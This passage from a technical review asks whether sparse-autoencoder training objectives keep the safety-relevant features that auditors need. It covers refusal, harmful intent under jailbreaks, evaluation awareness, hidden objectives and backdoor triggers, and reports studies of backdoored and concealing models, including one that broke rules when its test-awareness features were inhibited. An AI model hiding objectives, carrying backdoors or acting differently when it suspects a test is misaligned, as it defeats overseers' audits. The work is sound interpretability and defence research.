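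The penalty on large weights is essential. In the GPT-2 experiments, each group has 128 tokens and each activation has 768 entries, so an unpenalized probe could usually fit any labels perfectly from either the original activations or a poor copy. The distortion would then be close to zero however poor the dictionary was. Deshpande chooses $\lambda$ to prevent this, giving the probe the flexibility of about 32 free parameters per group.

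The training loss also needs a squared-error term. Deshpande proves that the distortion is zero for every target if and only if all dot products between activations in the group stay the same. Rotating all the activations together preserves these dot products. A new probe can be trained on the rotated activations, but the network's frozen later layers can't adjust to them. The squared-error term keeps the reconstruction in the coordinates those layers were trained on.

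### Equal error with different readouts

Deshpande uses a two-dimensional example to show that squared error and sparsity don't determine what stays readable. Two tokens have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One dictionary reconstructs them as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Both dictionaries have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per token.

Suppose a label is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. If the first token's nonzero entry is $t$, the probe predicts $t^2/(t^2+1)$. The prediction is 0.50 for the original activation and the second dictionary but 0.69 for the first dictionary, so the first dictionary has a distortion of 0.037. For a label that is 1 only on the second token, the first dictionary has no distortion and the second has 0.037, so the better dictionary depends on which label matters.

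The distorted prediction is closer to the correct value of 1, but the measure counts any change as distortion, including an improvement. If the first dictionary had shrunk the entry to 0.5 instead, the squared error would still be 0.25, but the prediction would fall to 0.20 and the distortion would be 0.09. Low distortion therefore means that a probe behaves as it would on the original activations, not necessarily that it is accurate.

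### Why protection requires a choice of tasks

To see which information the new loss favors, Deshpande replaces sparsity with a simpler limit, under which all reconstructions together can use only $r$ independent directions. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the total squared size of the activations along principal direction $i$. Omitting that direction costs

$$\sigma_i^2 \;\text{ under squared error}, \qquad \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\lambda}\right)^{2} \;\text{ under equally weighted readouts.}$$

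When $n\lambda = 1$, omitting a strong direction with $\sigma^2 = 100$ adds 100 times as much squared error as omitting a faint one with $\sigma^2 = 1$, but only about 4 times as much readout loss (0.98 versus 0.25). Weighting all readouts equally therefore narrows the gaps between directions but doesn't change their order, because the readout loss from omitting a direction still rises with $\sigma^2$. A dictionary with room for only one direction keeps the strong one under either loss.

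Declaring protected tasks can change the ranking of directions, because it multiplies each readout loss by a weight $\omega_i$. In the example, the dictionary keeps the faint direction instead of the strong one if the faint direction's weight is more than 3.9 times the strong one's. This ranking holds only when the tasks line up with the principal directions. Otherwise, the best solution may mix directions.

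Neither loss term depends on what later layers do, so preserving a feature that those layers ignore reduces the loss as much as preserving an equally strong one that they use. This isn't true under KL alone. These terms still don't protect dormant features, and rare features remain a problem because one that fires on one token in a million appears in only about one in 7,800 groups of 128 tokens.

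### Results on synthetic data and GPT-2

Deshpande tested protected tasks on synthetic activations in which the protected features were weaker than the rest. The test tasks were new combinations of the protected features. Compared with training on squared error alone, declaring protected tasks reduced distortion on the test tasks by 25.3%. Distortion fell in all ten runs, and reconstruction quality did not measurably decline.

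About half of this gain did not depend on protecting the right information. Distortion was 14.1% lower than in a control that shuffled the protected targets across examples, which implies that the control itself had roughly 13% lower distortion than training on squared error. Changing the weight on the protected tasks 16-fold made little difference, and the sharp switch in the simplified theory did not appear.

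The GPT-2 small experiments weighted all readouts equally, so no one has reported a test of this method's protected tasks in a language model. Deshpande trained three pairs of dictionaries on activations after block 8, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. The dictionaries in each pair shared their initial weights and training text and differed only in the loss. The readout term reduced distortion on new text by 10.6–11.4% and slightly lowered reconstruction error in all three pairs. Making the weight on this term eight times as large reduced distortion by 24% but raised reconstruction error by 7%.

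About two-thirds of random targets had clearly lower distortion under the new loss, and 9–10% had clearly higher distortion. But the targets that benefited in one run were barely more likely than others to benefit in the next, so a researcher couldn't count on equal weighting to preserve a given piece of information better.

Unlike KL training, the method can use stored activations, and each training step took only 21% longer than with squared error alone.

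### Readable information and usable information

Even if a new probe can read more from a reconstruction, the network may not be able to use that reconstruction better. Deshpande inserted the GPT-2 dictionaries into the network and measured the KL divergence on 2,048 passages of web text. The divergence was 1–3% lower than with the ordinary dictionaries, well within the requirement that it be at most 1% higher.

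The results were worse on the indirect-object task, in which the model identifies which of two people receives an object. In all three pairs, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary dictionaries. The readout loss doesn't protect the directions through which later layers read the names.

To test named concepts, Deshpande compared one pair of dictionaries for Pythia-160M on 113 labeled tasks. Probes limited to five latents scored 0.004 lower with the new loss in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. This isn't very surprising, because the loss doesn't reward concentrating a concept in a few latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a theoretical analysis of linear autoencoders, likewise treats reconstruction and the localization of information in single latents as separate quantities.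 For example, if one latent holds $u+v$ and another holds $u-v$, a probe on both can recover $u$, but neither latent alone tracks $u$.

Probes on the full reconstruction are a fairer test because the loss is meant to help them, and they scored almost the same for both dictionaries. Both dictionaries may already have preserved these concepts well, leaving little room for improvement. Most random targets also don't correspond to any concept, so average distortion may be lower mainly because of readouts nobody would want. With only one pair of dictionaries, the result is weak evidence about other models, but it gives no reason to expect equal weighting to produce better monitors.

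Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, take nearly the opposite approach and remove directions with little average influence on the model's final layer before training the dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, they removed 768 of the 2,304 directions. On SAEBench's concept tasks, probes on the remaining activations did better than probes on the full activations. On the 113-task benchmark, they did about as well or slightly better.

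Quiet directions may still contain information worth reading. The probes could use only a few coordinates, so the results show that the information became easier to find, but some of it may have been lost. The benchmarks also mostly test concepts that the model probably uses. The model did use the discarded directions, since removing them without inserting a dictionary lowered the loss recovered to 92–95%. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that a direction with little average influence may matter in particular contexts.

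### Other dictionaries built around named information

Several other methods protect information that a researcher specifies, but most tie it to particular latents instead of keeping it readable from the whole reconstruction.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one latent for each labeled concept and penalize it when its value differs from the label. They tested 26 concepts in Llama 3 8B: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. The best single latent identified a concept with 86% accuracy on average, compared with 70% in an ordinary dictionary. The ordinary dictionary needed 41 latents to match the 86%. Stronger supervision slightly worsened reconstruction.

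In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also reserve latents, in this case for 6 or 20 relations such as birth city, and leave at least 10,000 others free to reconstruct the rest of the activation. Other loss terms reduce correlations between the reserved and free latents and train the reserved ones to predict the answer to a question. In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on invented biographies, swapping one relation's latent for another's changed the answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. Yang and colleagues caution that the one-to-one match between latents and relations comes from the supervision and may not reflect how the model organizes the relations. For an auditor, a clean latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single feature for it.

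Two methods preserve a decision rather than a concept, which makes them closer to behavior training. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains a dictionary together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's own labels from a subset of the latents. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) can fine-tune a dictionary on reconstruction plus the KL divergence of a frozen classifier's output. Neither task term rewards keeping information that does not affect the chosen decision.

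| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the added loss protects |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande, with protected tasks | Targets for a family of tasks | The predictions of a new probe on the reconstruction |
| Härle and colleagues | Concept labels | A match between each concept and one latent |
| Yang and colleagues | Relation labels and correct answers | The same match, and answers predictable from the reserved latents |
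| Le Bail and colleagues | A model trained to classify text | The model's label, predicted from some of the latents |
| Stammer and colleagues | A trained classifier for one task | The classifier's output on the reconstruction |

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also adds concepts the user specifies, but first deletes the latents that score lowest on interpretability and steerability. Latents for unread features would probably score badly on steerability, so this method could delete the latents an audit needs.

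### The need to name the information in advance

All the methods in the table require the researcher to know what information to protect. Deshpande's guarantee covers combinations of the declared tasks, on the tokens used to measure those tasks. Declaring targets for medical and legal advice would also protect a weighted mixture of the two, but the guarantee would not cover any representation the model has of being tested.

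A researcher with labels can also train a probe on the original activations and avoid the dictionary's errors. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), such probes did better than SAEs on data unlike the training data, even after the paper's method had improved the SAEs. Protected tasks are therefore useful mainly when someone needs the dictionary for another reason, such as finding which other latents are active when a monitor raises an alarm. *Position* argues that the main value of SAEs is in discovering unknown concepts, and a list of known concepts can't direct that search.

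Huang and colleagues avoid the list by training a sparse encoder together with a second language model that reads its output. The encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts without access to the question the second model must answer, so it can't specialize in any one question. The sparse code still lost useful information. On one type of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions, the second model recognized the harmful request more than three times as often when it read the full activations. The encoder also learns by helping to predict the text that follows, so its training gives little reward for keeping information that doesn't help with this.

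## Case studies of safety-relevant features

The safety argument against training dictionaries to preserve model behavior is that this training is likely to discard the features auditors need most. Auditors want information that a model's ordinary output doesn't reveal, such as knowledge it never states, awareness of being tested, a hidden objective or a response to a backdoor trigger. A loss based only on the output gives a dictionary no reason to keep information that doesn't affect that output.

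Information that a model never states can still affect its predictions, and KL training rewards keeping a feature that shifts many predictions slightly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for knowledge that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B can't or won't state when asked. One example is the native language of people who wrote essays in English. A writer's native language affects which mistakes are likely to come next, so a model that infers the language can use it to predict the text. If it does, KL training would reward a dictionary for keeping that information.

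### Which quiet features the argument covers

The argument is strongest for *unread* features, meaning those that later layers don't use. Suppose a model's activations represent a request as harmful, but a jailbreak makes the model comply anyway. If later layers don't use this information on such prompts, KL training doesn't reward a dictionary for representing it there. The dictionary may still have a latent for harmful requests, because harmfulness affects the output when the model refuses. But KL training would allow that latent to stay off whenever a jailbreak succeeds, which is when it would be most useful for monitoring.

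*Dormant* features give no reason to prefer either objective, since neither rewards a latent for a trigger that never appears in the training text.

The argument may lead to the wrong conclusion for rare features. A backdoor response usually differs sharply from normal output, so omitting its trigger can raise KL substantially even if the trigger contributes little to the activation. This gives KL training an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because the training uses fixed text. Suppose a trigger makes the model switch to French. Once the first French words appear in the text, the model would continue in French even without the trigger, so omitting the trigger raises KL mainly at the switch.

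When a model has backup copies of a feature, the one copy that a KL-trained dictionary keeps may be enough to detect the associated behavior, but not to disable it or explain how the model produces it.

The same feature can also have little effect on the model's output for one kind of text and a large effect for another. A feature representing awareness of being tested may have no effect on web pages but change the model's answers in a safety test. Similarly, an objective that a model conceals when asked matters only if the model acts on it in some context, and in that context the feature affects the output. Whether a dictionary trained to preserve model behavior captures such features therefore depends largely on whether its training text includes these contexts.

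### Three replies and where they fail

A feature does no harm if later layers ignore it on every possible input. But KL training tests this only on the training text, and the model may use the feature on other inputs or start using it after further training.

A harmless feature can also be useful evidence. If a model can tell tests from real use, its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish the two. Evaluation awareness had shown only modest effects on behavior, but Anthropic still considered the trend worth watching closely. Researchers could not track this trend with a dictionary that dropped the distinction because its effects were small.

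Another reply is to train the dictionary on text that elicits the behavior. The refusal and backdoor cases below show that this can work very well, but the researcher needs some idea of what to elicit. With a KL loss, the text must also make the feature change the model's output. Prompts that resemble safety tests would activate a feature for being tested, but if the feature didn't change the model's answers, the dictionary could drop it without increasing the loss.

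The third reply is to use a hybrid objective that combines KL divergence with squared error. Squared error at the same layer protects strong unread features but not faint or dormant ones, and the KL term can still outweigh it when latents are scarce. Squared error at later layers didn't preserve the nearly unread direction at layer 10 of GPT-2. A hybrid also can't be relied on to keep information that squared error alone loses, as it does in the harmful-intent case below.

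### Refusal and the choice of training text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) changed the training text but kept the objective and every other setting fixed. They trained two ReLU dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of general text, with each passage formatted as a user's instruction. The other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

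They looked for the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had shown controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, they averaged the model's last-token activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did the same with each dictionary's reconstructions and compared the results.

The chat dictionary reproduced the direction much more accurately. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to reproduce the direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. So large a gap would have been hard to predict from the standard measures. On chat text, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and raised cross-entropy by 0.50, while the chat dictionary explained 81% and raised it by 0.39.

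Kissane and colleagues found that the latent capturing the refusal direction had a causal effect on refusal. Removing the latent's direction throughout the model reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the closest latent in the Pile dictionary reduced refusals less. That latent seemed to represent references to harm in general, and it often fired on harmful words instead of at the end of a harmful request.

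Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for any of the dictionary's roughly 33,000 latents to represent them. If so, the feature is missing because of both the training data and the dictionary size, and a much larger dictionary might have learned it from the same text. They didn't test this. They found that the text mattered more than the model. A dictionary trained on chat text with activations from the base model, before chat training, reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with activations from the chat model.

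The experiment used one small model and one dictionary per dataset, so the size of the gap may differ in other models. It still shows that a dictionary trained on squared error can miss an important, causal safety feature, and that training on different text can fix this. KL training on the Pile would probably have missed the feature too, since text such as encyclopedia articles seldom triggers refusals. On chat text, KL training should favor learning the feature because it determines whether the model refuses.

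### Harmful intent and linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They trained classifiers at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts. The most important test used about 3,900 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

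A prompt kept its harmful label even when a jailbreak made the model comply, so the task includes cases where the model may represent the harm without acting on it. The safety argument is about this kind of information.

Smith and colleagues measured three things that help locate a failure. A probe on the original activations tests whether the information is present, and a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction tests whether it is still there after reconstruction. A classifier that uses only a few latents tests whether the dictionary represents the information in a form a person could inspect.

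A linear probe on the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, so the information was clearly present. The same kind of probe on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on those prompts, but less than 0.002 lower on prompts like those in training. The reconstruction-trained dictionary had therefore discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but helped the probe generalize.

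No classifier using a single latent could fit even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it generalized less well than the probe. The researchers had expected interpretable features to generalize better.

The dictionary's training text explains part of the failure. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap between the latents and the probe, and it helped most when few latents were active. But it reduced the loss in the reconstruction by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. If these differences aren't noise, chat data mainly helped the dictionary gather the information into fewer latents and did much less to recover lost information. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so a shortage of relevant text can't easily explain the rest of the failure.

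The rest could come from the squared-error loss, too few latents, too much sparsity or imperfect training. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, so even an ideal dictionary might not have a latent for it. They didn't train a KL dictionary for comparison or intervene on the probe's direction to see whether the model uses it.

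Other comparisons also favor simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested dictionaries on classification in difficult conditions, where the researchers expected interpretable latents to help. The dictionaries outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods didn't consistently improve results. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than dictionaries.

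*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model recognizes that a question can be answered. This case is closer to unvoiced knowledge, because a model may know that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. In at least some of the tests on Gemma 2, probes on the residual stream did better than dictionary latents.

These comparisons give probes an advantage, because a probe learns from labels while a dictionary has to find the concept without them. Dictionaries also helped improve the probes in the harmful-intent study. While inspecting latents, the researchers noticed that one of the best predictors fired on question marks. It predicted well because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before training the final probes. However, Smith and colleagues note that other researchers have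 found similar flaws with simpler methods.

### Awareness of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the most direct test of whether a frontier model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Researchers found internal features related to evaluations and inhibited them while the model worked through simulated scenarios. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, these features were SAE latents that had become more active during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

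One of the latents responds to fake or suspicious content. When this latent was inhibited, the model broke rules or accepted serious harm in scenarios where it had otherwise refused or recognized a test. Across the experiments, inhibiting such features made unethical behavior more common, but never above the level in the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic then tested whether the features predict misalignment when nobody manipulates them. Researchers measured the activity of four features in 1,000 responses to 100 prompts designed to elicit misaligned behavior. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, this activity predicted which were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. The analysis used an earlier version of the model because the final version mentioned being tested so often that too few other responses remained.

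The features therefore have a causal effect under intervention, but their natural variation explains little of the difference between responses. These results are compatible because strong inhibition can change the model far more than natural variation does. They make Sonnet 4.5 a poor example of the safety argument, since the features affect the output on test prompts and KL training on such prompts would favor keeping them. Even KL training on web text might keep the latent for suspicious content, because signs that something is fake presumably help predict what comes next. It would not favor keeping a latent that fires only on safety tests.

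Anthropic's earlier dictionaries, such as the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, minimized squared error. If the evaluation latents came from a similar dictionary, then training on squared error can find such features, but a dictionary trained on KL divergence might have found them too.

### Reading activations as text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that replaces the dictionary with written descriptions. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimizes the squared error between the original and the rebuilt activation, as in a reconstruction-trained dictionary, but the information has to pass through text instead of a few active latents. The method explains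 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. They indicated this more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and less often after researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives the rates as 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% of real traffic. This suggests that training on squared error can preserve unspoken awareness of tests when the activation represents it strongly enough.

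The descriptions are weaker evidence than the rates might suggest, because they contain false details and the model that writes them could infer from a conversation's topic that the conversation looks like a test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. A description can identify an activation without mentioning the property a monitor needs.

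Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model with a hidden objective, which Marks and colleagues had built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). In that study, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams found it using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behavior and searches of its training data, so it is hard to say how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

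In the later test, AI agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the data that had caused it. This makes the result more relevant to real audits, where investigators may not know which data caused a problem. The test didn't include dictionaries trained with KL, but these may preserve a hidden objective anyway. If the objective shapes the model's answers in the dictionary's training text, omitting it should raise the KL loss.

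### Backdoors with and without the trigger in the training text

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. A fixed phrase triggers each backdoor, making the model continue an English prompt in French or German. They trained reconstruction dictionaries, mostly with JumpReLU, on text in which triggered examples made up 0%, about 0.02% or about 1% of the data.

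The researchers tested detection of the backdoor separately from control of it. For detection, they compared how often each latent fired at the end of the trigger and on ordinary text, including normal translation requests. They scored each latent with F1, which combines the share of triggers it fires on with the share of its firings that are on triggers. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. For control, they removed latents on triggered prompts or added a latent's direction to prompts without the trigger.

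The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. For the two conditions with triggers, it covers only the JumpReLU dictionaries, which gave the best combination of detection and control. The researchers trained many dictionaries in each condition, so figures in the same row can come from different dictionaries.

| Triggered share of training text | Best F1 (French / German) | Adding a latent: prompts that switch language | Removing latents: drop in triggered switches |
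|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 / 0.91 | 91% / 93% | No valid result in the runs with this steering |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 95% / 7% | 38 / 2 points |
| About 1% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 89% / 1% or less | 79 / 92 points |

The first row has no ablation result because, in the runs with the strongest steering, inserting the dictionaries cut the rate of triggered switches to 16% for French and 0% for German before the researchers removed any latents. The dictionaries had lost the signal from the trigger. An auditor who studied the model through such a reconstruction could conclude that the backdoor didn't exist.

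This fits the prediction that dictionaries trained on squared error don't learn dormant features. Some latents did fire on the trigger, as the theory allowed. But Antoun and colleagues found them by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The latents that switched the language so effectively were probably ordinary latents for French and German.

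Dictionaries trained without the trigger did better in later layers. At layer 26, the best French and German runs preserved the switch on 75% and 92% of triggered prompts, respectively. Removing selected latents lowered both rates to 39%. Earlier work by Antoun and colleagues may explain why later layers did better. It found that the trigger takes over the model's normal mechanism for choosing a language, so by layer 26 much of the signal has probably become an ordinary choice of French or German, which is common in the dictionary's training data. A dormant feature may therefore become detectable in later layers, once it has activated more common features.

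Latents that detected the trigger often did little to control the behavior. Some latents for the outputs of attention and MLP layers detected the trigger perfectly, yet removing them hardly changed the behavior and adding them rarely induced it. Latents in the residual stream controlled the behavior much more effectively. In one dictionary, removing the selected latents cut the rate of French output when the trigger was present from 82% to 3%.

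A latent that detects the trigger but has little effect on the output could still be an excellent alarm, yet it is the kind that KL training should be least likely to keep. The residual-stream latents strongly affect the output, so KL training on text that contains a few triggers should favor them, perhaps more than squared-error training does. Nobody has tested either prediction on these models.

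Training dictionaries on known triggers might also help detect unknown ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers had latents that detected both the French and the German trigger well, while the smaller model had none. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the two backdoors are very similar and the dictionaries' training data included both.

The study didn't train a linear probe for the trigger. Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the French trigger's signal passes through directions that ordinary probes for language miss. A probe for the wrong concept can miss a backdoor completely, even when it detects the language the backdoor produces.

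### Subtracting the original model

Backdoors usually enter a model through further training, so a researcher with a clean copy can look for what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year. The study used two kinds of dictionary, both trained to minimize squared error with an L1 penalty. One reconstructed the difference between the clean and backdoored models' activations, and the other, called a crosscoder, reconstructed both models' activations together.

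The difference dictionary had a latent that fired only when the trigger was present, whereas the best crosscoder latents were nearly useless in most settings. Kumar reports a recall of 25% for the difference dictionary, which is the maximum the scoring method allows. The method counts a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contain the trigger.

The result illustrates how squared error favors strong features. The difference between the models was only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in activations. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct everything the models share, so a latent for the backdoor improves its loss very little. Subtracting the clean model's activations removes most of this shared content without changing the form of the loss. Kumar notes that shrinkage from the L1 penalty may also have hurt the crosscoders, and that one with TopK-style sparsity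 might do better. The study didn't test whether the latents were causal or compare them with linear probes.

A researcher who knows the trigger can also use an existing dictionary. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, encodes both sets of activations with a public dictionary, and picks the latents that differ most between the two models. This avoids training a new dictionary, but it reveals only changes that the existing one can represent.

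*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) separates the effect of the trigger on a clean model, the effect of the poisoned weights on clean text, and an interaction that appears only when both are present, which is where dormant features become visible. The method then scores each latent by how strongly it fires and how much its direction favors the attacker's chosen answer. This scoring favors latents that directly promote that answer, so it could miss detectors like those Antoun and colleagues found, whose direct effect may be small.

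### Safety features in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses during training, so a flaw in it can spread to the chatbot. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK dictionaries on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. It first trained them to minimize squared error on 100 million tokens of general text, then fine-tuned them on a smaller set of safety data in which people had marked the better of two responses. The training text was therefore chosen to include examples that activate the safety concepts.

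To find safety latents, they compared each latent's total activity on chosen responses, $h^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $h^-$:

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}.$$

$C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all latents, which prevents latents that barely fire from getting extreme scores. If a latent's totals are 300 and 100 and $C$ is 100, its score is $200/500 = 0.4$. GPT-4o rated the latents with the largest scores as much more relevant to safety than random ones, and its ratings of a random sample usually matched those of human raters.

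Shi, Xie and colleagues kept 32 of these latents and used them to rank pairs of responses. When they reversed the labels on the pairs that scored as most supportive of safety and trained a new reward model, it became much worse at judging safety, with little effect on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety judgments. These results show that the latents identify data that matters for learning to judge safety, but not that they cause the original model's scores. Changing the latents directly would test that.

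Behavior training may be less suitable for reward models than for language models. A language model outputs probabilities for many thousands of tokens, while a reward model outputs one score. A small error in the final activation changes that score only through its component along one direction, the gradient. A dictionary trained to preserve the score could therefore discard most of the activation, including information about why a score is low, which an auditor would want.

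### The missing direct comparison

The table compares the dictionaries in these cases. None of the studies compares squared error with KL.

| Concept | Objective | Did it fire on the dictionary's training text? | Was it causal? | Did the dictionary catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Squared error | Rarely in the Pile, often in chat | Yes | Well only with chat text |
| Harmful intent | Squared error | Yes, after fine-tuning on chat | Not tested | Partly, across many latents |
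| Being tested, in Sonnet 4.5 | Probably squared error | Unclear | Yes, when inhibited | Yes |
| Language-switching backdoor | Squared error | In two of three conditions | Yes, in the residual stream | Yes with triggers in the text, unreliably without |
| Insecure-code backdoor | Squared error, on differences or on both models | Not stated | Not tested | Yes on differences, mostly not on both models |
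| Safety in reward models | Squared error | Yes | Tested only indirectly | Yes |

A short search found no study that trained both kinds of dictionary on one model and looked for the same safety concept in each. The closest substitute is Huang and colleagues' comparison of single latents for user attributes, but those attributes aren't hidden safety features. Karvonen's unlearning scores are also relevant to safety because they concern hazardous biology, but they can't detect a feature that the model represents without using.

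Gemma Scope 2 has some of what a direct test would need. A researcher with one of its dictionaries from before and after KL fine-tuning could look for the same concept in both. For some settings, the release also includes dictionaries trained from several random seeds, which would show how much latents differ by chance. McDougall and colleagues list finding hidden goals in auditing games among the problems they hope the release will help solve.

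The two most informative concepts to test would be a rare trigger and harmful intent under a successful jailbreak. One could train dictionaries on squared error, KL divergence and their sum, using the same initial weights and chat text, with triggers in about 0.02% of the text. A probe trained on each dictionary's reconstructions would show whether the dictionary kept the concept, and the accuracy of the best single latent would show how easily an auditor could find it. The KL dictionary should preserve the trigger at least as well as the squared-error dictionary, because the trigger strongly changes the model's output. If later layers don't use harmful intent once a jailbreak has worked, the KL dictionary should do worse on those prompts, and a probe on its reconstructions should fail where a probe on the original activations succeeds.
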